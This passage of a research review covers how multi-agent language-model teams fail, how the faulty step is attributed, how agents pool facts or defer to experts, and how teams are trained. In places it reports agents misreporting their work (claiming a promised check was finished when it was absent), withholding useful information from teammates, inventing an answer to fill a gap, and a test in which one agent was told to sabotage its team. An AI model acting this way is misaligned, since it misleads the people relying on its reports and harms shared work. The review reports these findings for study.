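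| System and test | Original | Better prompts | New workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, school mathematics | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, school mathematics | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The largest gain, 15.6 percentage points, means that ChatDev succeeded on five more of the 32 programs, though it still failed on most of the 32. On HumanEval, the same change led to about three more solved problems out of 164. With AG2, asking for verification in the prompt worked at least as well as adding a dedicated verifier. This agrees with the evidence on role-based teams, where good instructions accounted for much of the benefit. The looping workflow could also use more tokens than the original, so part of its gain may come from extra computation.

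### Do better models remove these failures?

Cemri and colleagues argue that more capable models will not be enough, because even an organisation of skilled people can fail if it is badly structured. Their repairs show that design matters when the model stays the same, but the claim depends on how a better model would perform with the original design, which the repairs did not test.

A more direct test is to count failures in teams or agents that use newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs with three models released since the original study, and incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones more clearly than any other mode:

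| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The problem persisted in models newer than those of 2024. It was much less common with Gemini 3 Flash than with GPT-OSS-120B, in both successful and failed runs. It is more common in failed runs partly by definition, since a run that ends with a confident wrong answer has usually passed a faulty check. The study also gives a percentage for each failure mode, but these match the original MAST figures and should not be read as a new count.

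Ma and colleagues ran three team designs with six models and found that upgrading the model did not reliably raise accuracy, which supports the claim that better models are not enough. GPT-5 mini had a median accuracy of 81%, GPT-5 nano 65% and the older GPT-4o mini 71%. But all six were small or inexpensive models, and nano is the smallest of the GPT-5 family, so its low score is weak evidence of how upgrading to a much stronger model would affect accuracy.

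Results from stronger models count against this claim. In Vals AI's tests, teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents passed more than 90% of the checks on whole web applications, with only a short instruction on how to divide the work. ChatDev with GPT-4o had completed a quarter of its small programs, despite its elaborate structure. The tasks and scoring differ too much for an exact comparison, but better models appear to prevent many failures that once looked like problems of organisation. A weaker version of the claim, that some failures will persist with better models, remains plausible. Testing it would require MAST labels for the strongest models of late 2026, which do not include the three models above.

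### Which failures need a second agent?

Most of the 14 failure modes can also occur in a single agent. It can ignore a requirement, repeat a step, lose part of its history, wander from the task, act against its own reasoning, stop too early or too late, and check its work badly. Only three modes clearly require a second agent: taking over another agent's role, withholding information from it, and ignoring its input. These account for 4.2% of the recorded failures. Adding conversation resets and failures to ask for clarification brings the total to 13.2%, but a single agent can also start over needlessly or fail to ask its user for clarification.

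*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep their own private information. It lists step repetition, loss of history and conversation reset as failures that require one shared process, the kind a single agent works in. It also adds failures that are not in MAST and that require separate agents, such as when no agent discovers that a teammate has a useful ability.

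Ordinary mistakes were also the most common cause of failure in other counts. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) classified failed runs by hand and found that incorrect code caused 48% of failures in a coding team built with AutoGen. The figure was 46% for SWE-Agent, which normally works as a single agent. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 29 and 39 failures, but they don't suggest that teamwork made bad code more common. Dividing the task badly caused another 34% of the AutoGen team's failures and none of SWE-Agent's.

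A failure mode that single agents and teams share can still be more common in teams. For example, a reviewer that never saw the user's request is likely to miss a violation of it. MAST would label this a verification failure, just as it would if a single agent checked its own work carelessly. MAST also describes failures within individual runs, so it leaves out some risks that appear only across a group. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian government, includes two of these: agents built on similar models may all fail on the same input, and conformity can produce a false consensus. The report does not measure how often these failures occur.

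For these reasons, a list of team failures cannot show that teams do worse. Suppose a team fails on 30 tasks out of 100 and a single agent with the same budget fails on 40. A researcher who studied only the team would find 30 examples of bad coordination, even though the team was the better choice. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) cites a failure rate of 74.7% for the HyperAgent team on a set of software repairs. Without a single agent's rate on the same repairs, that number mainly shows that the task was hard. The table of newer models also shows that up to half of successful runs contain a faulty check, so a recorded failure doesn't necessarily mean that the team failed the task.

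### Finding the decisive mistake

To repair a team, a developer needs to know which agent went wrong and at which step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for identifying both, with 184 failed runs from 127 teams. They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the decisive error.

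It is hard to tell from a log whether a mistake caused a run to fail, because that requires judging what would have happened without the mistake. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling 184 runs, or 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They sometimes had to revisit websites to check whether an agent had missed a fact or the page had never contained it.

In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze a run in which a team of agents had to find the character missing from a short computer program. The team answered "k" instead of the correct backtick. At step 8, a browsing agent returned an incomplete description of the programming language, which the lead agent passed on without checking at step 9. At step 12, an assistant agent invented a solution to fill the gap. Wang and colleagues blame step 12, because their model predicted that correcting either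 earlier step would not have fully rescued the run. But they did not test this by rerunning it. With a complete description, the assistant might have had no gap to fill, and their definition would then put the blame on step 8.

When Zhang and colleagues released the benchmark, the best results were 53.5% for naming the agent, with GPT-4o reading the whole log at once, and 14.2% for naming the step, with GPT-4o judging one entry at a time. Both figures are averages over short logs from automatically generated teams and much longer ones from Magentic-One, with and without the model being given the correct answer to the task. Random guessing would average 11.6% on steps, only slightly worse than the best method. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero.

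Wang and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. These are the scores for naming the exact step, and the GPT-4o rows are those in which the model knew the correct answer, as it does in DCFA:

| Method | Short logs (up to 10 steps) | Magentic-One logs (52 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 25.5% | 7.0% |
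| GPT-5, whole log at once | 15.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5, one step at a time | 27.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 with DCFA | 47.6% | 24.1% |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 helped little when the model read the whole log at once. DCFA helped more. It maps how each step depends on earlier ones, then estimates how much correcting a suspect step would improve the outcome. It takes about 300 seconds per log, compared with 15 for a single reading. In October 2026, Liao and colleagues improved on the previous best results by 4.4 points on the short logs and 3.45 on the long ones. There are 58 long logs, so the gain there amounts to two logs.

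Liao and colleagues explain that later agents can build on an early mistake, so the damage may not become visible until many steps later.

Even inaccurate attributions can be useful when combined across many runs. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault in Magentic-One. A developer could reasonably start by fixing that agent without trusting the attribution for any single run.

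### Silent failures and disagreeing judges

About 75% of the failures that Ma and colleagues recorded were silent, meaning the team finished normally and returned a plausible answer that was wrong or too incomplete to use. Crashes and timeouts together made up 8%, and most of the rest were empty answers.

Developers often use a language model to classify such failures from the output. Ma and colleagues gave three judge models the same final responses, correct answers and list of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether an answer was right but disagreed on the type of failure. For example, one team responded that its tools could not determine which country a politician came from. GPT-OSS-120B classified this as an empty answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a wrong fact. Ma and colleagues give no overall rate of agreement, so the size of the problem is unclear.

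Judges that read only the text of a run can also miss a failure. If a team gets stuck in a review loop and never submits its answer, a judge may find the correct answer in the log and mark the run as a success. A monitor that tracks the run as it happens would record that the team never submitted an answer.

Some of the disagreement may arise because there is no single right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) bases its benchmark on the assumption that one failure can have several valid explanations, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in an expanded version of Who&When have more than one acceptable answer. *DoVer*, a debugging method, tests an explanation by changing the suspected step and checking whether the task then succeeds. Its developers found that several changes could each repair the same failed run, so finding the easiest repair that works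 may matter more to the person fixing the system than knowing which agent was to blame.

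## Can agents pool what they know and follow the best among them?

A team can do better than its best member by combining facts that different agents hold, or by giving more weight to whichever agent knows most about the question. Language-model agents are unreliable at both. They often settle on an answer before any agent mentions the facts that would change it, and they tend to compromise with an expert when they should follow its judgement. They do much better when the software puts the relevant facts in every agent's context.

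### Three agents and two candidates

Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile to study how groups pool facts. The facts everyone shares favour one option, while the facts members hold separately favour another. Suppose three agents must choose between two job candidates, Anna and Ben. They all know the same three strengths of Anna's and one of Ben's. Each agent also knows one more strength of Ben's that the others don't.

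If every strength counts equally, each agent sees Anna ahead by 3 to 2, and all three vote for her. But together the agents know four of Ben's strengths, so Ben is the better choice. If one agent mentions its private fact, the other two see a tie. A second agent has to speak up before anyone sees Ben ahead, and since all three already agree, they have little reason to keep talking. Under Hu and colleagues' rule of debating only when votes differ, the agents would skip the discussion.

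### How well agents pool facts

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one, four agents choose where to take refuge. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels stocked with supplies, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The remaining two agents hold facts that rule out the tunnel to East Town, which leaves North Hill.

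Across 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, while one agent with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best groups, made of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, reached 67.1%, 31 points below the same model with all the facts. This comparison measures how much splitting up the information lowers scores, because no group member starts with all the facts. Putting everything in one context is usually better when a developer can do it.

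People find these tasks hard too. On three of them, human groups improved from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 groups improved from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when the model had all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more of their discussion on shared facts than on private ones.

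To find out where the agents went wrong, Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks:

| Type of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's facts go into its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that the agents could reason well enough once they had the facts. In the structured exchange, each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, each agent sums up the evidence and votes. These 18 tasks may exaggerate the gain from this method, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 17.3% on them in free discussion, compared with 55% on the full benchmark. Simply telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything helped less, raising their score on three tasks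 to 46.7%.

Newer models can do much better. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, had four agents plan staffing for the following week, using models from the Claude 5.5 and GPT-5.6 families. Each agent held one private fact and knew that the others did too. A run counted as a success if, for every role, the group's median estimate was within one worker of the correct number and the members agreed just as closely. Groups succeeded in 91.7% of runs when they exchanged estimates with explanations, but in 3.3% when they exchanged only numbers. Of the 20 failures among groups that exchanged explanations, 19 came from the smallest Claude model, Haiku.

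An example shows why agents do so badly when they share only numbers. Suppose the usual need is 10 workers, and each agent knows one of four private facts, each of which adds two. Every agent estimates 12, so the average is also 12, but the right answer is 18. An agent could work this out by noticing that each of the others had also added two, but only Claude Opus 5.5 did so, in 8 of 40 runs.

Success fell to 38.3% on a harder version, in which two agents described the same contract in different units and one fact cancelled another. Claude Sonnet and Opus succeeded in 78 of 80 runs, but the three GPT-5.6 models succeeded in only 10 of 120. Gao did not test a single agent with all the facts, so the GPT models may have struggled with the problem itself rather than with pooling the facts.

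More capable models do not always share more information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that some capable models withheld useful information even though sharing it had no downside for them and they had been told to maximise the group's revenue. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated in all 50 runs and the much weaker GPT-5 nano did so in 45 of 49, but Google's Pro-tier model never did.

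### When one agent knows best

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams follow an expert. In two tasks from psychology, four agents ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. In a third task, a hidden profile, they ranked candidates for student president. The researchers made one agent the expert by giving it the official reasoning about the items or all the hidden facts about the candidates. They told some teams which agent was the expert and instructed them to start from its ranking. The agents discussed the task for four rounds and then voted.

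The table gives the ranking error, which adds up how many places each item is from its correct position, so lower is better:

| Task | Expert alone | Team not told who the expert is | Team told | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Discussion did no clear harm when all four agents had the expert's information. The loss came from mixing the expert with three agents that knew less, and identifying the expert barely helped on the survival tasks. Pappu and colleagues attribute the loss to compromise. In one discussion of the moon survival task, the expert explained that a heater was of little use because the crew was on the sunlit side and their suits controlled the temperature. Another agent called these points valid but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place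 as a compromise.

If a team compromises by counting every opinion equally, its answer moves further from the expert's as the team grows. Suppose the expert ranks an item 13th and everyone else ranks it 5th. The average is 9th in a team of two, 7th in a team of four and 6th in a team of eight. In the experiments, teams did fall further behind the expert as they grew from two agents to eight, with correlations between size and shortfall of 0.32 to 0.59.

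Transcripts from the moon and student-president tasks fit this account because teams that compromised more made larger errors and teams that deferred more made smaller ones. The pattern was not significant on the sea task. Like Bertalanič and Fortuna, Pappu and colleagues suspect that training makes agents too agreeable, but did not test this. The ranking tasks used only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small, old models.

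Stronger instructions recovered much of the loss. An automatically optimised prompt, which told agents that the safest strategy was to copy the expert exactly, cut the moon error from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert's own error in that test was 13.6. But a team that copies its expert gains nothing from the other members.

Compromise may also protect a team from a bad member. When one agent was given the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the team, the results hardly changed. These teams had no expert, and each condition had only three runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a team that defers to experts would be easier to sabotage.

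### The 41% loss on benchmarks

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of four different models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. They report that teams fell short by up to 41.1%, but this is a relative gap from the score a team would get by always picking a right answer if any member had one. Comparing teams with their best single model gives a different picture:

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Best single model | Team not told | Team told | At least one member right |
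|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83% | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

Teams that weren't told which member was the expert came within two points of their best member on four benchmarks and fell well short on MATH-500. Teams that were told beat their best member on four benchmarks, but the researchers identified the expert on each question by checking which model had answered correctly, which a team in actual use could not do. Stated confidence is a poor substitute, because agents in Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates reported barely higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

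Discussion also beat a plain vote on every benchmark, most clearly on Humanity's Last Exam, where it doubled the score. Debate seldom beats voting among copies of one model, but here GPT-5 scored 29% and its three teammates 12.5% to 15%, so they often outvoted it when it was right. Discussion led some of them to switch to its answer. But a buyer who already knew that GPT-5 was the strongest could have got about the same score for much less money by using it alone.

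### Two features in one program

Programmers face both problems when they change the same code, because each knows things about their own part that the others need. For *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 such tasks. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of a program and could send messages to its partner. The benchmark then merged the two copies, and both features had to pass their tests. In one task, one agent changed how a program saved images while the other added backups to the same process.

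Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps. They reduced the number of conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents used them much more to agree on who would edit which lines than on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their functions should use.

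Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and sorted the causes into three groups:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations about the partner | 42% | An agent hears its partner's plan, then writes code as if the partner's part will not exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promises a check at certain lines and reports it finished, but the merged program lacks it |
| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

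*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If no system could pass those, a score of 25% on the full set would be about 35% on the rest, but single agents' scores would rise in the same proportion.

### Stronger models and the partner's instructions

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, ran a similar test with Claude Opus 4.8. Some requests were contradictory, meaning that obvious ways of meeting them clash. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, another wants it in descending order, and both agents rewrite the same line. Other requests were complementary, so the two parts had to fit together. Success meant meeting both requests:

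| Set-up | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent handles both requests | 62% | 86% |
| A lead agent gives each request to a subagent | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents take turns | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| In parallel, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| In parallel, with messages and the partner's full request | 56% | 83% |

The 16% is low partly because the researchers kept only contradictory tasks whose separate solutions fail when merged. The last two rows are more informative. Agents that could ask each other anything did little better than agents unaware of each other, but agents that received their partner's request word for word did almost as well as the single agent. On contradictory tasks, though, this set-up cost 2.7 times as much as a single agent. As in HiddenBench, agents could use the missing information but often failed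 to get it by talking.

Taking turns cost about the same as working in parallel, but the second agent had to wait. Agents overwrote their predecessor's work in 30% of handovers when shown the history of earlier edits and in 15% without it, often because they mistook the other agent's changes for failed attempts at their own task.

### Shared workspaces and enforced rules

Agents benefit more from seeing each other's code than from discussing it. In CooperBench's 50-task test with GPT-5.5, pairs that could only exchange messages completed 13 tasks, while pairs that also shared a code repository completed 28. A single agent completed 24. On the full set of tasks, CooperBench (2026) reports 51% for pairs with a shared repository, 56% for a single agent, and 61% for a team with a lead agent, a shared task list and a scratchpad, though the team was the slowest of the three.

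Software can also prevent clashes directly. In *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026), an agent must claim a file before editing it, and the system refuses if another agent has already claimed it. Two Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents built a financial ledger this way, and a language model rated its quality at 0.669 out of 1. A single agent with the same time limit scored 0.544, and two agents working separately scored 0.456. The pairs could use about twice as much computation as the single agent.

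When agents don't keep their commitments, the system needs to enforce them. In *Relic*, when a problem recurs, agents propose a rule, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared interface, and the software enforces it. Pairs of agents using this system completed 28 of 47 CooperBench tasks, compared with 26 for a single agent. Pairs without it did worse than the single agent. In another test, newly added agents produced correct behaviour 25.4% of the time without the rules, 34.6% when they could read them and 41.2% when the software also enforced them.

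A shared record can keep agents from repeating one another's failures. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), nine agents post proposals, results and failed approaches to a record they can all read. On 24 biomedical tasks, they ranked on average at the 74th percentile of human entries, compared with the 66th for a single agent. The two setups had the same computing budget for experiments, but the nine agents may have used more tokens.

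Developers can also reduce the need to coordinate by giving closely connected files to the same agent. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) reports that such a system passed 68.1% of tests on one benchmark, compared with 56.8% for agents working in sequence, and took 45% less time. Claude Code's agent teams, which organised themselves, passed 54.1%.

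## Can agents be trained to collaborate better than prompts make them?

Training can improve a team much more than prompting, at least with small models and problems whose answers a program can check. *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of Qwen3-4B agents on six sets of mathematics problems. A prompted pair averaged 43%, and trained pairs 55% to 64%. On a much larger scale, the Chinese company Moonshot trained a lead agent to delegate web research. Its team beats the same model working alone, but by only about three percentage points on BrowseComp when the single agent manages its context well. Neither comparison includes a single agent with the same training, so some of the benefit may come from training rather than collaboration.

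### What joint training changes

Most of the teams in earlier experiments consist of models trained to answer a user, not to work with other agents. Developers connect these models and write prompts for them but don't change their weights. *MAS-OPD* (2026), which proposes a training method for teams, cites surveys that find most work still focuses on how teams run rather than on training them. Many failures of pairs that weren't trained together, such as broken promises about who will write which code, seem to come from a lack of practice. Joint training can provide that practice by rewarding agents over thousands of attempts for keeping their promises, whereas a prompt can only tell them to do so.

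The usual method is reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, and a program or another model scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the weights to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

### Who earned the reward?

With a team, the score usually arrives at the end and belongs to everyone. Consider the treasure chest problem again, where the right total is 595 gems and a common mistake gives 665. A solver proposes a total, and a checker accepts or replaces it. The team earns a reward of 1 if the final total is right and 0 if it is wrong. These are four invented runs:

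| Run | Solver | Checker | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 595 | Accepts it | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 665 | Corrects it to 595 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 595 | Changes it to 665 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 665 | Accepts it | 0 | −1 |

The last column comes from a widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples several attempts at the same question and compares each reward, rᵢ, with the others:

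Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. Both are 0.5 here. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The checker's reward matches its performance in all four runs, but the solver's doesn't. The solver gets +1 for a wrong total in run 2 and −1 for a right one in run 3. The average advantage is zero for both its right and wrong totals, so the solver learns nothing about the problem from these runs.

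More runs help if the checker is reasonably good. Suppose it accepts 90% of right totals and corrects 30% of wrong ones. The solver then gets an average reward of 0.9 for a right total and 0.3 for a wrong one. It can learn from that difference, although many individual rewards are still misleading. But if the checker learns to correct 80% of wrong totals, the gap shrinks to 0.1, which gives the solver little training signal to avoid mistakes.

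Rewarding the solver for its own first total would fix runs 2 and 3, but it would not reward the solver for setting out its working so that the checker can follow it.

The same difficulty arises within a message. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if a solution has nine correct steps and one wrong multiplication, all ten get the same credit or blame.

### Comparing like with like

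The group in GRPO also has to be a fair one. Suppose the solver and checker receive separate rewards, and the solver has the harder job. Over four runs the solver earns 0, 0, 0 and 1, while the checker earns 1, 1, 1 and 0. The advantages depend on whether the software puts all eight messages into one group or keeps the roles apart:

| Message | One group | Grouped by role |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's one success | +1 | +1.73 |
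| Each solver failure | −1 | −0.58 |
| Each checker success | +1 | +0.58 |
| Checker's one failure | −1 | −1.73 |

In a single group, the solver's advantages add up to −2 and the checker's to +2. On balance, training would discourage what the solver writes merely because solving is harder than checking. With separate groups, each role's advantages add up to zero, and the solver's rare success gets the most credit.

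Turns matter for the same reason. Suppose a solver's first drafts are right 40% of the time and its second drafts, written after reading the checker's advice, are right 70% of the time. If both are in the same group, an ordinary second draft looks good and an ordinary first draft looks bad. A method called AT-GRPO therefore groups messages by both agent and turn. DrMAS, the main baseline for Wang and colleagues, groups them by agent and question but combines all of an agent's turns, so a run in which the solver speaks five times counts five times in the solver's average.

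Even grouping replies by turn makes the comparison only approximately fair. By the second turn, each run has its own history, so one solver may have received much better advice than another. A strictly fair comparison needs several replies to exactly the same text, which takes more sampling.

### Rewards for discussion

Researchers have tried several ways to divide the credit. MALT trains each role separately, with its own signal. MAGRPO extends the group comparison to several agents and gives them a shared reward. MAPoRL adjusts a verifier's score according to how answers change during the discussion and how much an agent influences the others, so an agent can earn credit for talking a teammate out of a mistake. Such a reward must still include correctness, because rewarding influence alone would train agents to be persuasive even when they are wrong. CoMAS bases its rewards on the agents'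 judgements of one another's contributions.

Wang and colleagues argue that all such scores discard useful information. If a checker writes "13 × 163 is 2119, not 2123", the solver can learn from a single number that something was wrong, but not what. Their method, OPSD4MAS, uses the content of later messages to judge earlier ones.

After a run, an external model reads up to four messages that followed a given message and extracts corrections, warnings, confirmed claims and strategies. The agent's own model then scores its original message twice, once with the ordinary context and once with these facts added. Each token's credit is

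δ = log p(token | context and facts) − log p(token | context).

A token's credit is about +1.1 if the facts raise its probability from 0.2 to 0.6, and about −1.1 if they lower it from 0.6 to 0.2. Training combines this credit with GRPO and gradually reduces the credit's weight. The trained agents work without the external model or any knowledge of later messages.

In one run, the agents were looking for a rectangle with whole-number sides and had reduced the problem to finding two factors of 2123. The solver pointed out that 13 × 163 is 2119 and that the correct factors are 11 and 193, which give a rectangle of 21 by 203. This correction helped to assess the checker's previous message, but later messages can also be wrong. In another run, the solver proposed a formula that gave −7/13 for the first term of a sequence, although the question gave that term as 1.

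OPSD4MAS filters the facts in two stages. It first ranks them by whether runs that followed them tended to succeed. Then it removes one fact at a time to see how the message's token probabilities change, and keeps the facts that push them in the direction the message's reward supports. The second stage removed the false formula, which had passed the first.

Without the second filter, the method did worse than ordinary GRPO, which averaged 49.6% on three sets of competition problems. Adding the raw later messages lowered the average to 33.2%, and adding extracted facts with only the first filter gave 43.0%. With both filters, the average was 64.9%.

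### Training against better prompts

The full comparison covers six test sets, and every agent that answers questions starts from Qwen3-4B. The averages below give each set equal weight:

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single agent, no further training | 42.2% |
| Solver and checker, prompts only | 43.2% |
| AFlow, which searches for a better team design | 44.4% |
| DrMAS with GRPO | 55.5% |
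| CoMAS | 55.9% |
| DrMAS with DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 58.2% |
| OPSD4MAS | 64.3% |

AFlow is the fairest test of better prompting, because a much larger Qwen model designed its workflow. It gained about one point over the simple prompted team, while GRPO training gained 12. This is good evidence that training improves these agents more than redesigning their workflow does.

OPSD4MAS's lead over the other trained teams is less certain. Its largest gains are on small problem sets, including two with only 30 problems each. If every problem counts equally, its lead over the GRPO team falls from 8.9 points to about 3.7, while the GRPO team's lead over the prompted team falls from 12.2 to about 8.3. OPSD4MAS may also have gained knowledge from the external model that the GRPO team did not receive.

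### Moonshot's agent swarm

Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model to lead an agent swarm. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines a swarm as a system in which a lead agent creates subagents during the task, chooses their roles and tools, and runs them in parallel. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls Kimi K2.5 the most openly documented commercial model with a lead agent trained for this job.

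Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), describes avoiding the credit problem by training only the lead agent. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. The training software treats their reports like web search results, so it rewards or penalises only the lead agent's decisions. Moonshot began with small subagents to save computation and later moved to larger ones. The drawback is that the subagents never learn to write more useful reports, so the lead agent has to learn to work with the reports it gets.

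The lead agent's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf.

The last term, r_perf, measures whether the final result is correct and good. A lead agent trained only on this reward tended to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse, so r_parallel rewards it for creating subagents. But the agent can earn that reward by starting many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, so the middle term, r_finish, rewards it for subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only r_perf counts.

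It also limits the lead agent by critical steps instead of total steps. At each stage t, the software adds the lead agent's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,ₜ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ).

Suppose a search takes 30 steps, and the lead agent uses one step to divide it among three subagents. If each subagent gets 10 steps, the search takes 11 critical steps. If they get 4, 6 and 20, it takes 21. The lead agent therefore learns to divide the work evenly as well as to delegate it.

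But critical steps measure how long the team takes, not its total work. If a fourth subagent spent eight steps repeating a teammate's search, the balanced team would still take 11 critical steps, while the subagents' total would rise from 30 to 38. The limit on critical steps therefore gives no reward for such useless delegation but doesn't penalize it.

Moonshot chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as broad web searches, long-document analysis and large batches of downloads. The prompts did not tell the lead agent to delegate. During training, both its accuracy and its use of parallel subagents rose.

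### Scores and time saved

K2.5's swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, and Moonshot compares this with 60.6% for the model alone, a gain of 17.8 points. That single agent had no method for dealing with a full context. When the software discarded its accumulated history each time the context filled up, K2.5 alone scored 74.9%, and the swarm's lead shrank to 3.5 points. These are the BrowseComp scores for K2.5 and its successors, from the technical report and from Moonshot's announcements, Kimi's *Kimi K2.6* and Kimi's *Kimi K3*:

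| Model | Alone, no context management | Alone, with context management | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5 | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| K2.6 | – | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| K3 | 90.4% | 91.2% | – |

The gap of about three points for K2.6 is similar to the one for K2.5, even though the newer swarm can use up to 300 subagents instead of 100. K3 alone, a stronger model with a context of a million tokens and no context management, scored about four points higher on this test than K2.6's swarm.

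WideSearch suits the swarm better because its tasks require finding many separate facts. Its F1 score combines the share of required items a system finds with the share of its entries that are correct. K2.5 scored 72.7% alone and 79.0% with the swarm, and K2.6 later scored 80.8% alone. The gain from using the swarm was larger on Moonshot's own swarm benchmark, from 41.6% to 58.3%, but Moonshot built those tasks to reward parallel work.

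The time savings are more impressive. Moonshot reports that the swarm reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent, with the largest saving at the highest target. The technical report describes this as execution time, but the Kimi announcement of K2.5 gives the same range for the reduction in critical steps. Some steps take longer than others, so users may see a different speedup. The announcement also reports an 80% cut in total running time in internal tests, equivalent to a fivefold speedup.

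### Did the single agent get the same training?

In the mathematics experiments, the single Qwen3-4B received no further training, while the trained teams practised on about 17,000 problems. Its score of 42.2% is therefore a fair baseline for the prompted team but not for the trained ones. Reinforcement learning often improves a single model on mathematics too, and a Qwen3-4B trained alone on the same problems might have closed much of the gap.

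Moonshot's case is less clear-cut. The single agent is K2.5, which had extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and search. But the published comparison does not include a single agent trained on the swarm's special tasks with the same computing budget. It also omits the most direct test of prompts against training, an untrained lead agent instructed to delegate to the same subagents. The swarm's gain could therefore come from simply having subagents, and the special training might have added little. The survey of orchestration traces notes that Moonshot's public account lacks the details needed to reproduce the training or its ablations (tests that remove one component at a time).

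### New partners and new tasks

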